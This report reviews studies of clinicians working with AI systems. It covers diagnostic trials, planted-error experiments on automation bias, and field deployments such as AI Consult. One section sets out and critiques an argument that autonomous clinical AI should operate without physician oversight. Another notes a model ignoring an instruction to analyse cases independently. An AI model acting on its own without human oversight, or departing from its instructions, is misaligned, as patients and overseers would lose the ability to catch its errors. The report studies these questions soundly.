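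This last result seems to conflict with the advice to have people think about a case before they see a score, but they can both be right. Clinicians who see the AI's output early may be more inclined to agree with it, which raises their accuracy when it is right and lowers it when it is wrong. If the AI is usually right, showing its output early will improve average accuracy, even though it leaves clinicians less able to catch the AI's errors.

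The 52 studies covered medical AI in general, whereas *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians who worked with language models. In studies that tested clinicians alone, the model alone and the two together, clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone. The quality of their documentation improved, but factual error rates remained high, at roughly 26% to 36%. Three studies measured time and found no overall saving. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

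### From chatbot to colleague

In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues published a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The model did not significantly improve their scores. The model alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for doctors who used only conventional resources. Doctors who used the model scored significantly lower than the model alone. Goh and colleagues thought the doctors might have lacked skill and experience in prompting it.

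Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, tested whether a different way of working would help. Some of them had worked on the 2024 trial, and they reused its cases and scoring. They used a long prompt, without retraining, to instruct a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently and then set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Doctors could then question it freely.

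The trial included 70 US physicians, of whom 39 were residents still training in their specialty and 31 were attendings who had finished. Each had an hour for up to six cases. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned sessions to one of two arrangements. In one, 27 doctors could use the AI's analysis from the start. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Graders who did not know the source of an answer scored it on a 19-point scale covering the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

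| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first and then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors, given before they saw the AI's analysis. The rise from 75% to 82% therefore compares the same doctors before and after they saw it, and some of the rise may come from taking a second look at the case. The difference between 75% and 85% is better evidence because it compares randomly assigned groups.

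Neither group outscored the AI. Everett and colleagues report no significant difference between the AI's score and the assisted doctors' scores, but the AI's score came from only 30 outputs, five for each case. A sample that small could easily miss a real difference of a few points, so the trial does not show that the assisted doctors matched the AI. The AI's score may also be too low, because the AI suggested seven next steps without ranking them and the graders counted only the first three.

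Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The doctors pasted their answers into the system, and the AI did not always ignore them as instructed. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. This copying makes the AI less useful as a second opinion because it becomes more likely to repeat the doctor's mistakes than to catch them. Doctors also caught some of the AI's mistakes. For example, one pointed out that it had described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever, and the AI acknowledged the error.

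Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the redesign. Scores for the AI alone and for doctors with conventional resources were similar in both trials, which supports this explanation. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, so experience may account for some of the gain. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to the plain chatbot or the redesigned one would show how much of the gain came from the redesign.

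### MIRA and the simulated emergency department

Written cases give the doctor all the facts at once, but in a more demanding test, the doctor or the AI has to ask for them. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, built MIRA, a system that works through emergency cases inside a simulated hospital record system. It questions a patient played by another AI program, orders tests, interprets the results, prescribes drugs, and decides on procedures and admission. At each step it can choose from more than 85,000 actions.

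MIRA and two groups of doctors worked through the same 311 cases from real patients' records. MIRA made the right diagnosis in 87.8%, as The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports. Four experienced specialists were right in 78.1%, and a mixed group of residents and specialists in 71.1%. The study compared MIRA with doctors, as Yu and colleagues had done with MYCIN, but did not test doctors working with MIRA.

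The journal's published referee reports show how much a score like this depends on the comparison group. The first version of the paper included only the mixed group of six doctors, four of them residents. Referees objected that this group could not represent physicians in general, and the researchers added the four specialists, who had 7 to 11 years of experience.

One referee also disputed the scores for prescribing drugs that patients were already taking, which were 94.6% for MIRA and 5.1% for the doctors. Many emergency doctors write "continue home meds" and leave the full list to a colleague, but the scoring treated this as a complete failure. The referee argued that the gap measured compliance with a prompt that had told MIRA to list every drug. The researchers then gave the doctors credit for the phrase. Even so, the specialists' choices differed from the hospital record in 11.5% of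 medication decisions. The referee suggested that either several treatments were acceptable, which would make it unfair to mark doctors against the record, or the simulation had given them too little information.

Other objections concerned the cases. The researchers had left out patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous, and every remaining case had one of eight main diagnoses. The simulated patient answered from hospital summaries written after the fact, so one referee called it a "perfect historian". Another referee thought the task suited an AI agent better than a person. The records were publicly available, so the models behind MIRA may have been trained on them.

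Topol reports in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that MIRA also ordered more blood tests than the specialists did, 51% of those available compared with 28%, but fewer scans. Some of its advantage in diagnosis may therefore come from having more information. However, MIRA ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, which newer models have since overtaken, so the study may understate what current systems can do.

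A companion study of AMIE, a Google system for managing patients over several visits, shows how quickly such results become outdated. AMIE's specialised design improved performance a great deal with an older base model but, The Decoder reports, made almost no difference with a newer one. Better models could also reduce the benefit of a carefully designed way for doctors and AI to work together, or increase it if they are better at discussing a case, and trials that used a single model can't show which will happen.

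### The case for leaving the doctor out

Jakob Kather, who led the MIRA team, compares AI agents like MIRA to an aircraft's autopilot. In TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), he says that physicians will always have ultimate responsibility. Two months later, in the medical journal *JAMA*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) that a supervising physician may soon do harm. They reject the prediction that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care while AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

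In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, proponents of autonomous clinical AI claim that language models already rival or outperform doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving quickly, while doctors who depend on it may lose their skills. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who tries to correct it will probably make its results worse. They conclude that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

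Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises studies in which AI systems diagnosed difficult cases more accurately than physicians. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. In another, a Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as doctors did. Those doctors had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and internet access they would normally turn to, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they handle such cases in practice.

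In one trial involving real treatment, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Some of the speed may come from the program always being available.

The claim about supervising doctors relies heavily on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and the review of 52 clinical studies, but both support a narrower conclusion. When the AI alone did better than the person alone, teams did worse than the AI on average, and the person nearly always made the final decision. Other arrangements might work better. Vaccaro and colleagues say their results don't make combining people and AI a bad idea, and they want researchers to look for ways to divide the work so that each does what it does best. The loss may also be small. In the tool-to-teammate trial, doctors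 who saw the AI's analysis first scored two points lower than the AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

Emanuel and colleagues also use chess as an analogy. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By their account, a person without computer help last beat a computer playing alone in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and computers. The 2005 date makes sense only for serious games against top programs, since a casual player can still beat a weak one.

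Computers could only surpass the teams if the teams had once been ahead, so the dates suggest a period, perhaps lasting years, when the best programs beat the best players but a person could still improve a program's play. This counts against the idea that a person becomes a burden as soon as the AI is consistently better than the person. But people eventually stopped improving the programs' play, which supports the essay.

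Chess also suits computers unusually well. Both sides see the whole board, the rules never change, and every game ends with a clear result that a program can learn from. A doctor, by contrast, may notice something about a patient that is never recorded, and may not find out for months whether a treatment worked.

The essay includes several caveats. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and liability, regulation and payment rules make it hard to test AI alone on real patients. A few studies since 2024 found that doctors matched or beat AI, for instance in diagnosing an intermittent irregular heartbeat and in cases with unusual features. Language models can behave unpredictably when testers try to mislead them. Surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures still need people.

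Some of the authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI primary-care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Ezekiel Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, and that Curai would benefit if regulators stopped requiring human oversight. These interests are good reason to check the evidence closely, but they do not make the argument wrong. Professional bodies that defend the physician's role also have interests in the outcome.

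### Replies, and the limits of a fixed task

Physicians reacted angrily, though not all rejected the prediction. Prasad, a physician, thinks it is "absolutely possible" that AI alone will make some medical decisions better than doctors who use it. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. That may be true, but it does not refute the essay's claim, which covers only five cognitive tasks and could hold for all of them.

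*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians* is a harder reply to answer. Most of the studies in the essay it responds to measure process, and many use simulated patients. Ranji draws on decades of attempts to improve hospitals by measuring what staff do. Some process measures, such as whether a doctor follows a guideline, are associated with better health for patients, but hospitals adopted others on weak evidence. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure.

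Apart from the insulin trial, the experiments in this section mostly gave people and systems a fixed set of cases and scored their answers against a key. This is a good way to measure relative accuracy, because everyone faces the same cases and researchers can change one thing at a time. But the doctor and the system read the same written case, so the doctor cannot override the system based on facts that only the doctor knows. A fixed task may therefore understate what doctors can add in practice. It may also make them look better than they would in practice, since doctors in a one-hour study do not have other patients waiting.

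Trials can also miss rare errors. If an AI makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 cases, a trial with 254 cases, the number that Everett and colleagues analysed, would have a 78% chance of including no such mistake. Without one, the trial could not show whether doctors would catch it, even though catching such mistakes is one of the main reasons for keeping doctors involved.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and found that most of the evidence concerned interpreting diagnostic material, with less on choosing treatments. The studies defined effectiveness inconsistently. According to a survey in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), most studies comparing physicians with AI used simulated or written cases and do not establish that the systems are safe or effective for real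 patients.

Topol would like to see randomised trials that compare patients' outcomes under AI alone, clinicians alone, and the two together. He does not expect them soon. Such trials would be expensive and hard to run, and the models are improving so quickly that the ones tested might be obsolete before the results came in.

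## Experiments on whether practitioners catch a system's mistakes

To test whether practitioners catch a system's mistakes, some researchers make the system err on chosen cases and count how often practitioners correct it.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. An apparent AI system recommended an answer for each sound. The researchers told participants that it had scored 96% in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first ten cases, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen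 also came from a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

In the first ten cases, participants were right 81% of the time, less often than the AI. They must therefore have overturned at least 9.5% of its correct recommendations. When its accuracy fell to 60% and then 50%, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided participants. In the last ten cases, they were right 58% of the time.

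Half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the recommendation. The accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly over the session, so the sounds had not become harder. By the end, some of these participants were abandoning correct answers because a broken system recommended different ones.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: the doctor and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they at least do no worse than the doctor alone. Participants failed to meet the first standard when the AI was good and the second when it was bad.

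Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 reported a decline. Because each question had only two possible answers, a doctor who realised that the AI was always wrong could have been right every time by choosing the opposite answer.

A decline in the AI's accuracy is hard for a doctor to notice. Suppose she is right 80% of the time alone and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She will disagree with a 90% accurate AI in 26% of cases, with a 60% accurate one in 44%, and with a 50% accurate one in 50%. Over ten cases, disagreements would rise from about three to about five, which could easily be chance. When they disagree, she also has to decide who is wrong. Participants seem to have blamed themselves, because their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than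 their trust in the AI. In the last block, however, she would disagree in 80% of cases, so this arithmetic explains less of what happened there.

The blocks always came in the same order, and the researchers cannot separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from the effect of the mismatched pictures. Participants also had only a recording and a few details, such as sex and age group, with no patient to examine.

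### Doctors who could see the outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed doctors the result of every decision they made, which might be expected to help them catch an AI's mistakes. In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

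The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates. On average, the doctors rated it 70 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

The second experiment tested 118 other doctors with a drug that had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The correct rating was now zero, but the doctors' average ratings were 68 and 47.

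The labels partly determined what evidence the doctors saw. Judging whether a drug works requires comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and in the first experiment the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. This explanation fits the second experiment less well, because the average doctor treated 11 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. That allows only a rough comparison, but it should rarely suggest a benefit anywhere near 47 points.

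The AI's label accounts for the gap of about 20 points between the groups. The rest of the overestimate probably comes from people's general tendency, even without AI, to credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have had good reason to defer to the AI. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental, and doctors learn to work within established classifications. These reasons are a reasonable defence of how they treated the patients, particularly early in the session, but a weaker defence of the effectiveness ratings, which they gave after seeing all 60 outcomes. The researchers recruited participants online and took their word that they were doctors.

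### Planted errors in medical images

An earlier experiment shows how much experience helps. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for every image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

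| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, cautions that these figures do not transfer directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The readers also saw a suggestion for every image, so the experiment did not measure how well they read images unaided.

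*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, readers caught a median of 71% without it and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Readers also looked at those images slightly less closely when using the software, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the drop in cancers caught, so readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them.

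False alarms had no such effect. On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, readers cleared 39% when they used it and 21% when they worked alone. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked one of these images when they worked alone, but only two did when they saw the AI's marks, which had low suspicion scores. The low scores may have reassured them.

Missed cancers may have done more damage than false alarms because they leave nothing on the screen to check, while a radiologist can examine a marked spot and reject it. But false alarms can still mislead less experienced people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans that the AI had wrongly marked as unremarkable when they worked without it, and 23% when they worked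 with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually good or bad reader could change the results.

### Good advice given too little weight

All of these errors involve following bad advice, but practitioners can also make too little use of good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured this, in which 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. They worked under four arrangements: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predicted probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both. The AI had not used the history, so only the radiologists could contribute that information. The researchers scored every estimate against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists,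 because most chest conditions have no definitive test.

The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' average performance improved when they saw the clinical history, but not when they saw the AI's predictions.

To measure how much weight radiologists gave the AI, the researchers had some of them read the same X-ray with and without the AI's prediction, at least two weeks apart. The difference between a radiologist's two estimates shows how much the prediction changed their assessment. The researchers then estimated how much it should have changed, based on how often the condition was present for each combination of the radiologist's and the AI's estimates.

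Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two errors when using an AI's predictions. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. Radiologists also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how the two errors interact. A radiologist thinks the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If the AI has detected something she missed, its prediction might justify multiplying her odds by 6, which would give 3 to 1, or 75%. Because she underweights the AI, she multiplies them by only about 2.4 and arrives at 55%, which is too low. If the AI's prediction instead rests mostly on a shadow she has already taken into account, it should multiply her odds by perhaps 1.5, for a probability of 43%. But she treats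 it as new evidence and again arrives at 55%, which is now too high.

According to the researchers' model, underweighting alone would leave radiologists better off with the AI than without it. They do worse with the AI in some cases only when they also make the second error, counting the same evidence twice. These losses cancelled the gains in other cases, so the average did not rise.

Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists' underweighting of the AI's estimates to the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015. It is a milder failing than outright rejection, because the radiologists still moved their estimates towards the AI's.

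The finding is compatible with the mammography studies, in which radiologists relied on the AI too much, because people can make both mistakes: relying on a system too much and relying on it too little. The heart-sound participants did both in a single session, overturning good recommendations at the start and accepting bad ones later. General scepticism would not correct both mistakes, so a useful remedy has to help practitioners tell good outputs from bad ones.

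Agarwal and colleagues conclude from their calculations that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's prediction with their own assessment correctly. If they did, many more cases would go to radiologists with the AI's help.

### Explanations

A practitioner who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still spot a false step in the reasoning behind it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to each diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group had no AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for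 each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Output shown | Accuracy of the model's first diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over the control group | How often they followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

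The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. Part of the advantage of seeing the reasoning came from better advice, since the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the accuracy of the advice, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong. The comparison also rests on very few errors, because the model gave a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning in only four cases.

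The list did badly even though it resembles how doctors normally consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that five named options make a list look complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. Doctors who reject a wrong diagnosis also still have to find the right one. The model alone scored higher than every group of radiologists.

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the areas that most influenced the output. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) that such a map shows where the software found something but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing. His warning fits Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of pooled experiments, which found no average benefit from explanations.

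### Confidence displays

Displaying a system's confidence in each case should help practitioners focus their effort on the doubtful ones. A radiologist, for example, can rely more on the AI when its confidence is high and on her own reading when it is low.

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the AI gave its predictions as probabilities. Radiologists' diagnoses improved when the AI was highly confident but got worse when it was uncertain. An uncertain prediction contains little information, so it should have left their own estimates almost unchanged. The AI also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure but worsened those of radiologists who were confident. Everyone who saw the AI's predictions saw probabilities, so the experiment cannot show whether a plain yes or no would have done better or worse.

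The British mammography study is more hopeful, because readers dismissed a false alarm that came with low scores. But the display could not help them find a cancer that the software failed to mark, because it showed no score for areas below 10 out of 100. A confidence display can only help with errors that the system is unsure about. Overall accuracy figures may also do harm. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that quoting an accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt their own judgment instead of the AI.

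Practitioners can also misread a score. Pesapane points out that an output of 87 does not necessarily mean an 87% chance of cancer. It does only if the system is calibrated, and a system calibrated at one hospital may not be calibrated at another where cancer is more or less common.

### Judging before seeing the advice

If a doctor commits to an answer before seeing the AI's, the AI's answer cannot shape how she looks at the case, and she can treat it as a second opinion. Pesapane calls this order the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

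Schlicker and colleagues preregistered the prediction that judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation would help. It did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last ten cases, when the AI was always wrong, the result was the opposite of what they had predicted. Participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, while those who saw the recommendation first were right 65% of the time. With 24 people in each group, the size of this gap is uncertain, but the experiment gives no sign that judging first protects against the AI's mistakes.

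One possible explanation is that judging first makes every disagreement more obvious. Participants in that group gave their own answers, then repeatedly saw different ones from a system that was supposedly 96% accurate. Their confidence in their first answers fell over the session, even though those answers were as good as before. A doctor who sees the recommendation first may never form a firm answer of her own, so she is less likely to feel contradicted.

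Other results are mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order in which radiologists worked with and without the AI affected the quality of their diagnoses. The tool-to-teammate trial and the review of 52 clinical studies leaned towards early advice, but most of the AI they covered was usually right, so they do not show which order is better when the AI fails. The earlier work that Sterz and colleagues cite favoured thinking before seeing the advice.

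Judging first also leaves a record of what doctors thought before the AI could influence them, which is useful whether or not they then revise their judgment correctly. Schlicker and colleagues needed these first answers to tell that the sounds had not become harder. A hospital that kept such records could watch for a growing gap between its doctors' judgments and its software's, and investigate even if no individual doctor had noticed a problem.

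### Training on known failures

Training could work by teaching practitioners the general lesson that AI makes confident mistakes, or by teaching them exactly where a particular system fails, for instance on scans from a new machine.

The available evidence is about general training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI could choose to consult a language model. According to a summary in the newsletter AI-Rx, 44 doctors who had taken 20 hours of training, including how to spot a model's errors, diagnosed six cases. Half received error-free suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with errors planted in three of the cases. According to the newsletter, the training did not prevent automation bias. Because every doctor in the trial had taken the training, the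 trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Aranzazu Vinas, who led the study with the invented drug, is more optimistic. She says in DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) that training in critical thinking reduces the tendency to see an effect where none exists. Her experiments did not test such training on doctors using a faulty AI.

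Experienced radiologists did better in the mammography and aneurysm studies, which suggests that knowledge of the task protects people better than general warnings do. But that knowledge takes years to acquire, and even the most experienced group in Dratsch and colleagues' study got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Warning practitioners about a specific weakness would be quicker, but someone would have to find the weakness first. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers, who can compare results across thousands of patients, to monitor systems as well.

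### Workload, repeated use and rare errors

Participants in these experiments had unusually good conditions for catching mistakes. Those in the heart-sound study wore good headphones in a quiet room, could replay each recording as often as they liked, and could take a break halfway through. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit. Participants also did not risk a complaint or a lawsuit if they overrode a correct recommendation. A hospital radiologist has a queue of scans, and checking the software's output takes extra time. In the British study, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

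However, practitioners at work can examine the patient, ask a colleague or order another test, which might expose some errors that participants missed.

Most of the experiments lasted one or a few sessions, whereas a hospital may use the same software for years. Over that time, practitioners could learn where the software fails, if they find out which of its answers were wrong. Long use could also make them less watchful. Dratsch and colleagues gave the readers ten correct suggestions before the first error, far fewer than they would see in months of reliable service.

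The planted errors were also far more common than errors in a good system would be. The AI was wrong in 20 of the 40 heart-sound cases, in 12 of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and in 28 of the 60 mammograms in the British one. If screening software wrongly cleared one cancer in every 2,000 mammograms, a radiologist who read 5,000 a year would have two or three chances a year to catch such an error. If she missed one, she might not find out until the patient came back with symptoms.

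## What happened to patients when systems entered practice

An accurate system helps a patient only if the practitioner consults it, acts on its output, and thereby changes the course of the illness. Trials in working clinics can study all of these steps, most of which are missing from experiments with written cases and stored scans. Many trials, however, measure only what practitioners do, such as whether they order a recommended test, because changes in patients' health are harder to detect.

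### AAPHelp

Tim de Dombal's team at the University of Leeds built AAPHelp, one of the first decision support systems that doctors used on their own patients. It diagnosed the causes of acute abdominal pain, and several hospitals used it over two decades. Some patients need an urgent operation, but in most cases doctors cannot find a cause. According to *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance*, doctors in earlier studies got 40% to 73% of these diagnoses right, and the best result with aids such as standard forms, mathematical models or computers was 91.8%.

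*Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAPHelp worked. The doctor recorded the patient's history and examination on a structured paper form, and someone entered the answers into the program. The program listed possible diagnoses with a probability for each, and the doctor decided what to do. On its first computer, a diagnosis could take 20 minutes.

The program used naive Bayes, which starts with how common each disease is and multiplies that by how often each of the patient's signs occurs in people with the disease. In an invented example, 30% of patients have appendicitis and 70% have unexplained pain. A patient has one sign that occurs in 80% of appendicitis cases and 40% of the others, and a second that occurs in 60% and 20%. Appendicitis scores 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144 and unexplained pain scores 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.056, so the probability of appendicitis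 is 0.144/(0.144 + 0.056), or 72%. The method is "naive" because it assumes that the signs are unrelated among people with the same disease.

In the 1980s, the Leeds team tested AAPHelp in eight British hospitals, in one of the first randomised trials of computer decision support. They suspected that a simple comparison of doctors with and without the system would be misleading, so they separately tested the structured forms, the computer's output and feedback to doctors on what had happened to patients. After six months, the forms alone had raised the share of correct diagnoses from 45.7% to 56.7%. Adding the feedback raised it further, almost to the level of hospitals with the full system. The team concluded that changes in how doctors worked, including more disciplined data collection, had mattered more than the computer's advice.

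Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, reports that the rates of serious errors and unnecessary surgery both halved. He gives the number of hospitals as 12, which differs from the number Wong and colleagues give, although both cite the same 1986 paper. These benefits came from the intervention as a whole, and the accuracy results suggest that hospitals could have achieved much of the benefit with a paper form and regular feedback.

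AAPHelp did much worse when a team tried it in Copenhagen. The worked example shows one way this can happen. If only 10% of patients at another hospital have appendicitis, the same two signs give a probability of 40%, but a program still using the first hospital's figures will report 72%. Later versions used data from several countries, and in studies of more than 15,000 patients the differences between sites were much smaller.

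At a Scottish centre, the program's accuracy also fell, from 78% to 55% over 15 years. It was more accurate than every clinician there at the start, but by the end it was less accurate than the resident doctors' average, which had stayed about the same. Wong and colleagues treat this as an early example of data drift, a decline caused by changes in patients or record-keeping.

However, one of them, Susan Clamp, worked on the original project and recalls an unpublished finding that doctors had gradually stopped using AAPHelp for obvious cases, which suggests another explanation. For example, if the program was right in 90% of obvious cases and 55% of difficult ones, and two-thirds of cases were obvious, its overall accuracy would be about 78%. If doctors then entered only the difficult cases, its accuracy would fall to 55% even if neither the program nor the patients coming to the hospital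 had changed. But this can't be the whole explanation if the resident doctors' scores came from the same increasingly difficult cases, because their average should have fallen too unless they had improved.

### Advice on treatment and advice on diagnosis

Hunt, Haynes and colleagues reviewed 68 randomised trials of decision support in 1998. According to Wyatt's summary of their results, advice on treatment or preventive care clearly improved clinical practice in 33 of 45 trials (73%), while diagnostic advice did so in only one of five. Five trials is a small number, but if both kinds of advice were equally likely to succeed, a result this poor for diagnosis would occur only about 3% of the time.

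Wyatt's explanation is that doctors seldom need help with diagnosis. Many patients have a chronic disease their doctors already know about, and in others a specific test often settles the diagnosis. Among physicians given online access to the medical literature, 41% of searches were about choosing a treatment and 6% about diagnosis. Advice on prevention may also be easier to accept. A doctor who has forgotten that a patient is due for a vaccination can agree with a reminder immediately, but when a system's diagnosis differs from her own, she has to decide which is wrong.

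Sometimes something other than the practitioner's decision holds up patients' care. Wyatt describes ACORN, a program that advised on patients with chest pain in an emergency department. It hardly improved their care because the delays came mostly from a shortage of beds on the cardiac unit, so patients would still have waited even if doctors had followed every recommendation.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

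AI Consult, a decision support system that gets its advice from a language model, has had one of the most thorough tests in live care, at Penda Health's primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years, then complete a supervised internship, and often have no senior doctor to ask.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier systems that Penda had tried. In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced a rule-based system that reminded clinicians of national guidelines for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to the guidelines was above 90%, compared with a national baseline of 40%, although Penda was running other improvement programmes at the same time. But the rules covered too few of the situations clinicians met. The first version of AI Consult, in February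 2024, could comment on any case, but clinicians had to click a button for its advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

The second version, in January 2025, runs without a request. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, with a summary of local guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

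- Green means it has no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open the message.
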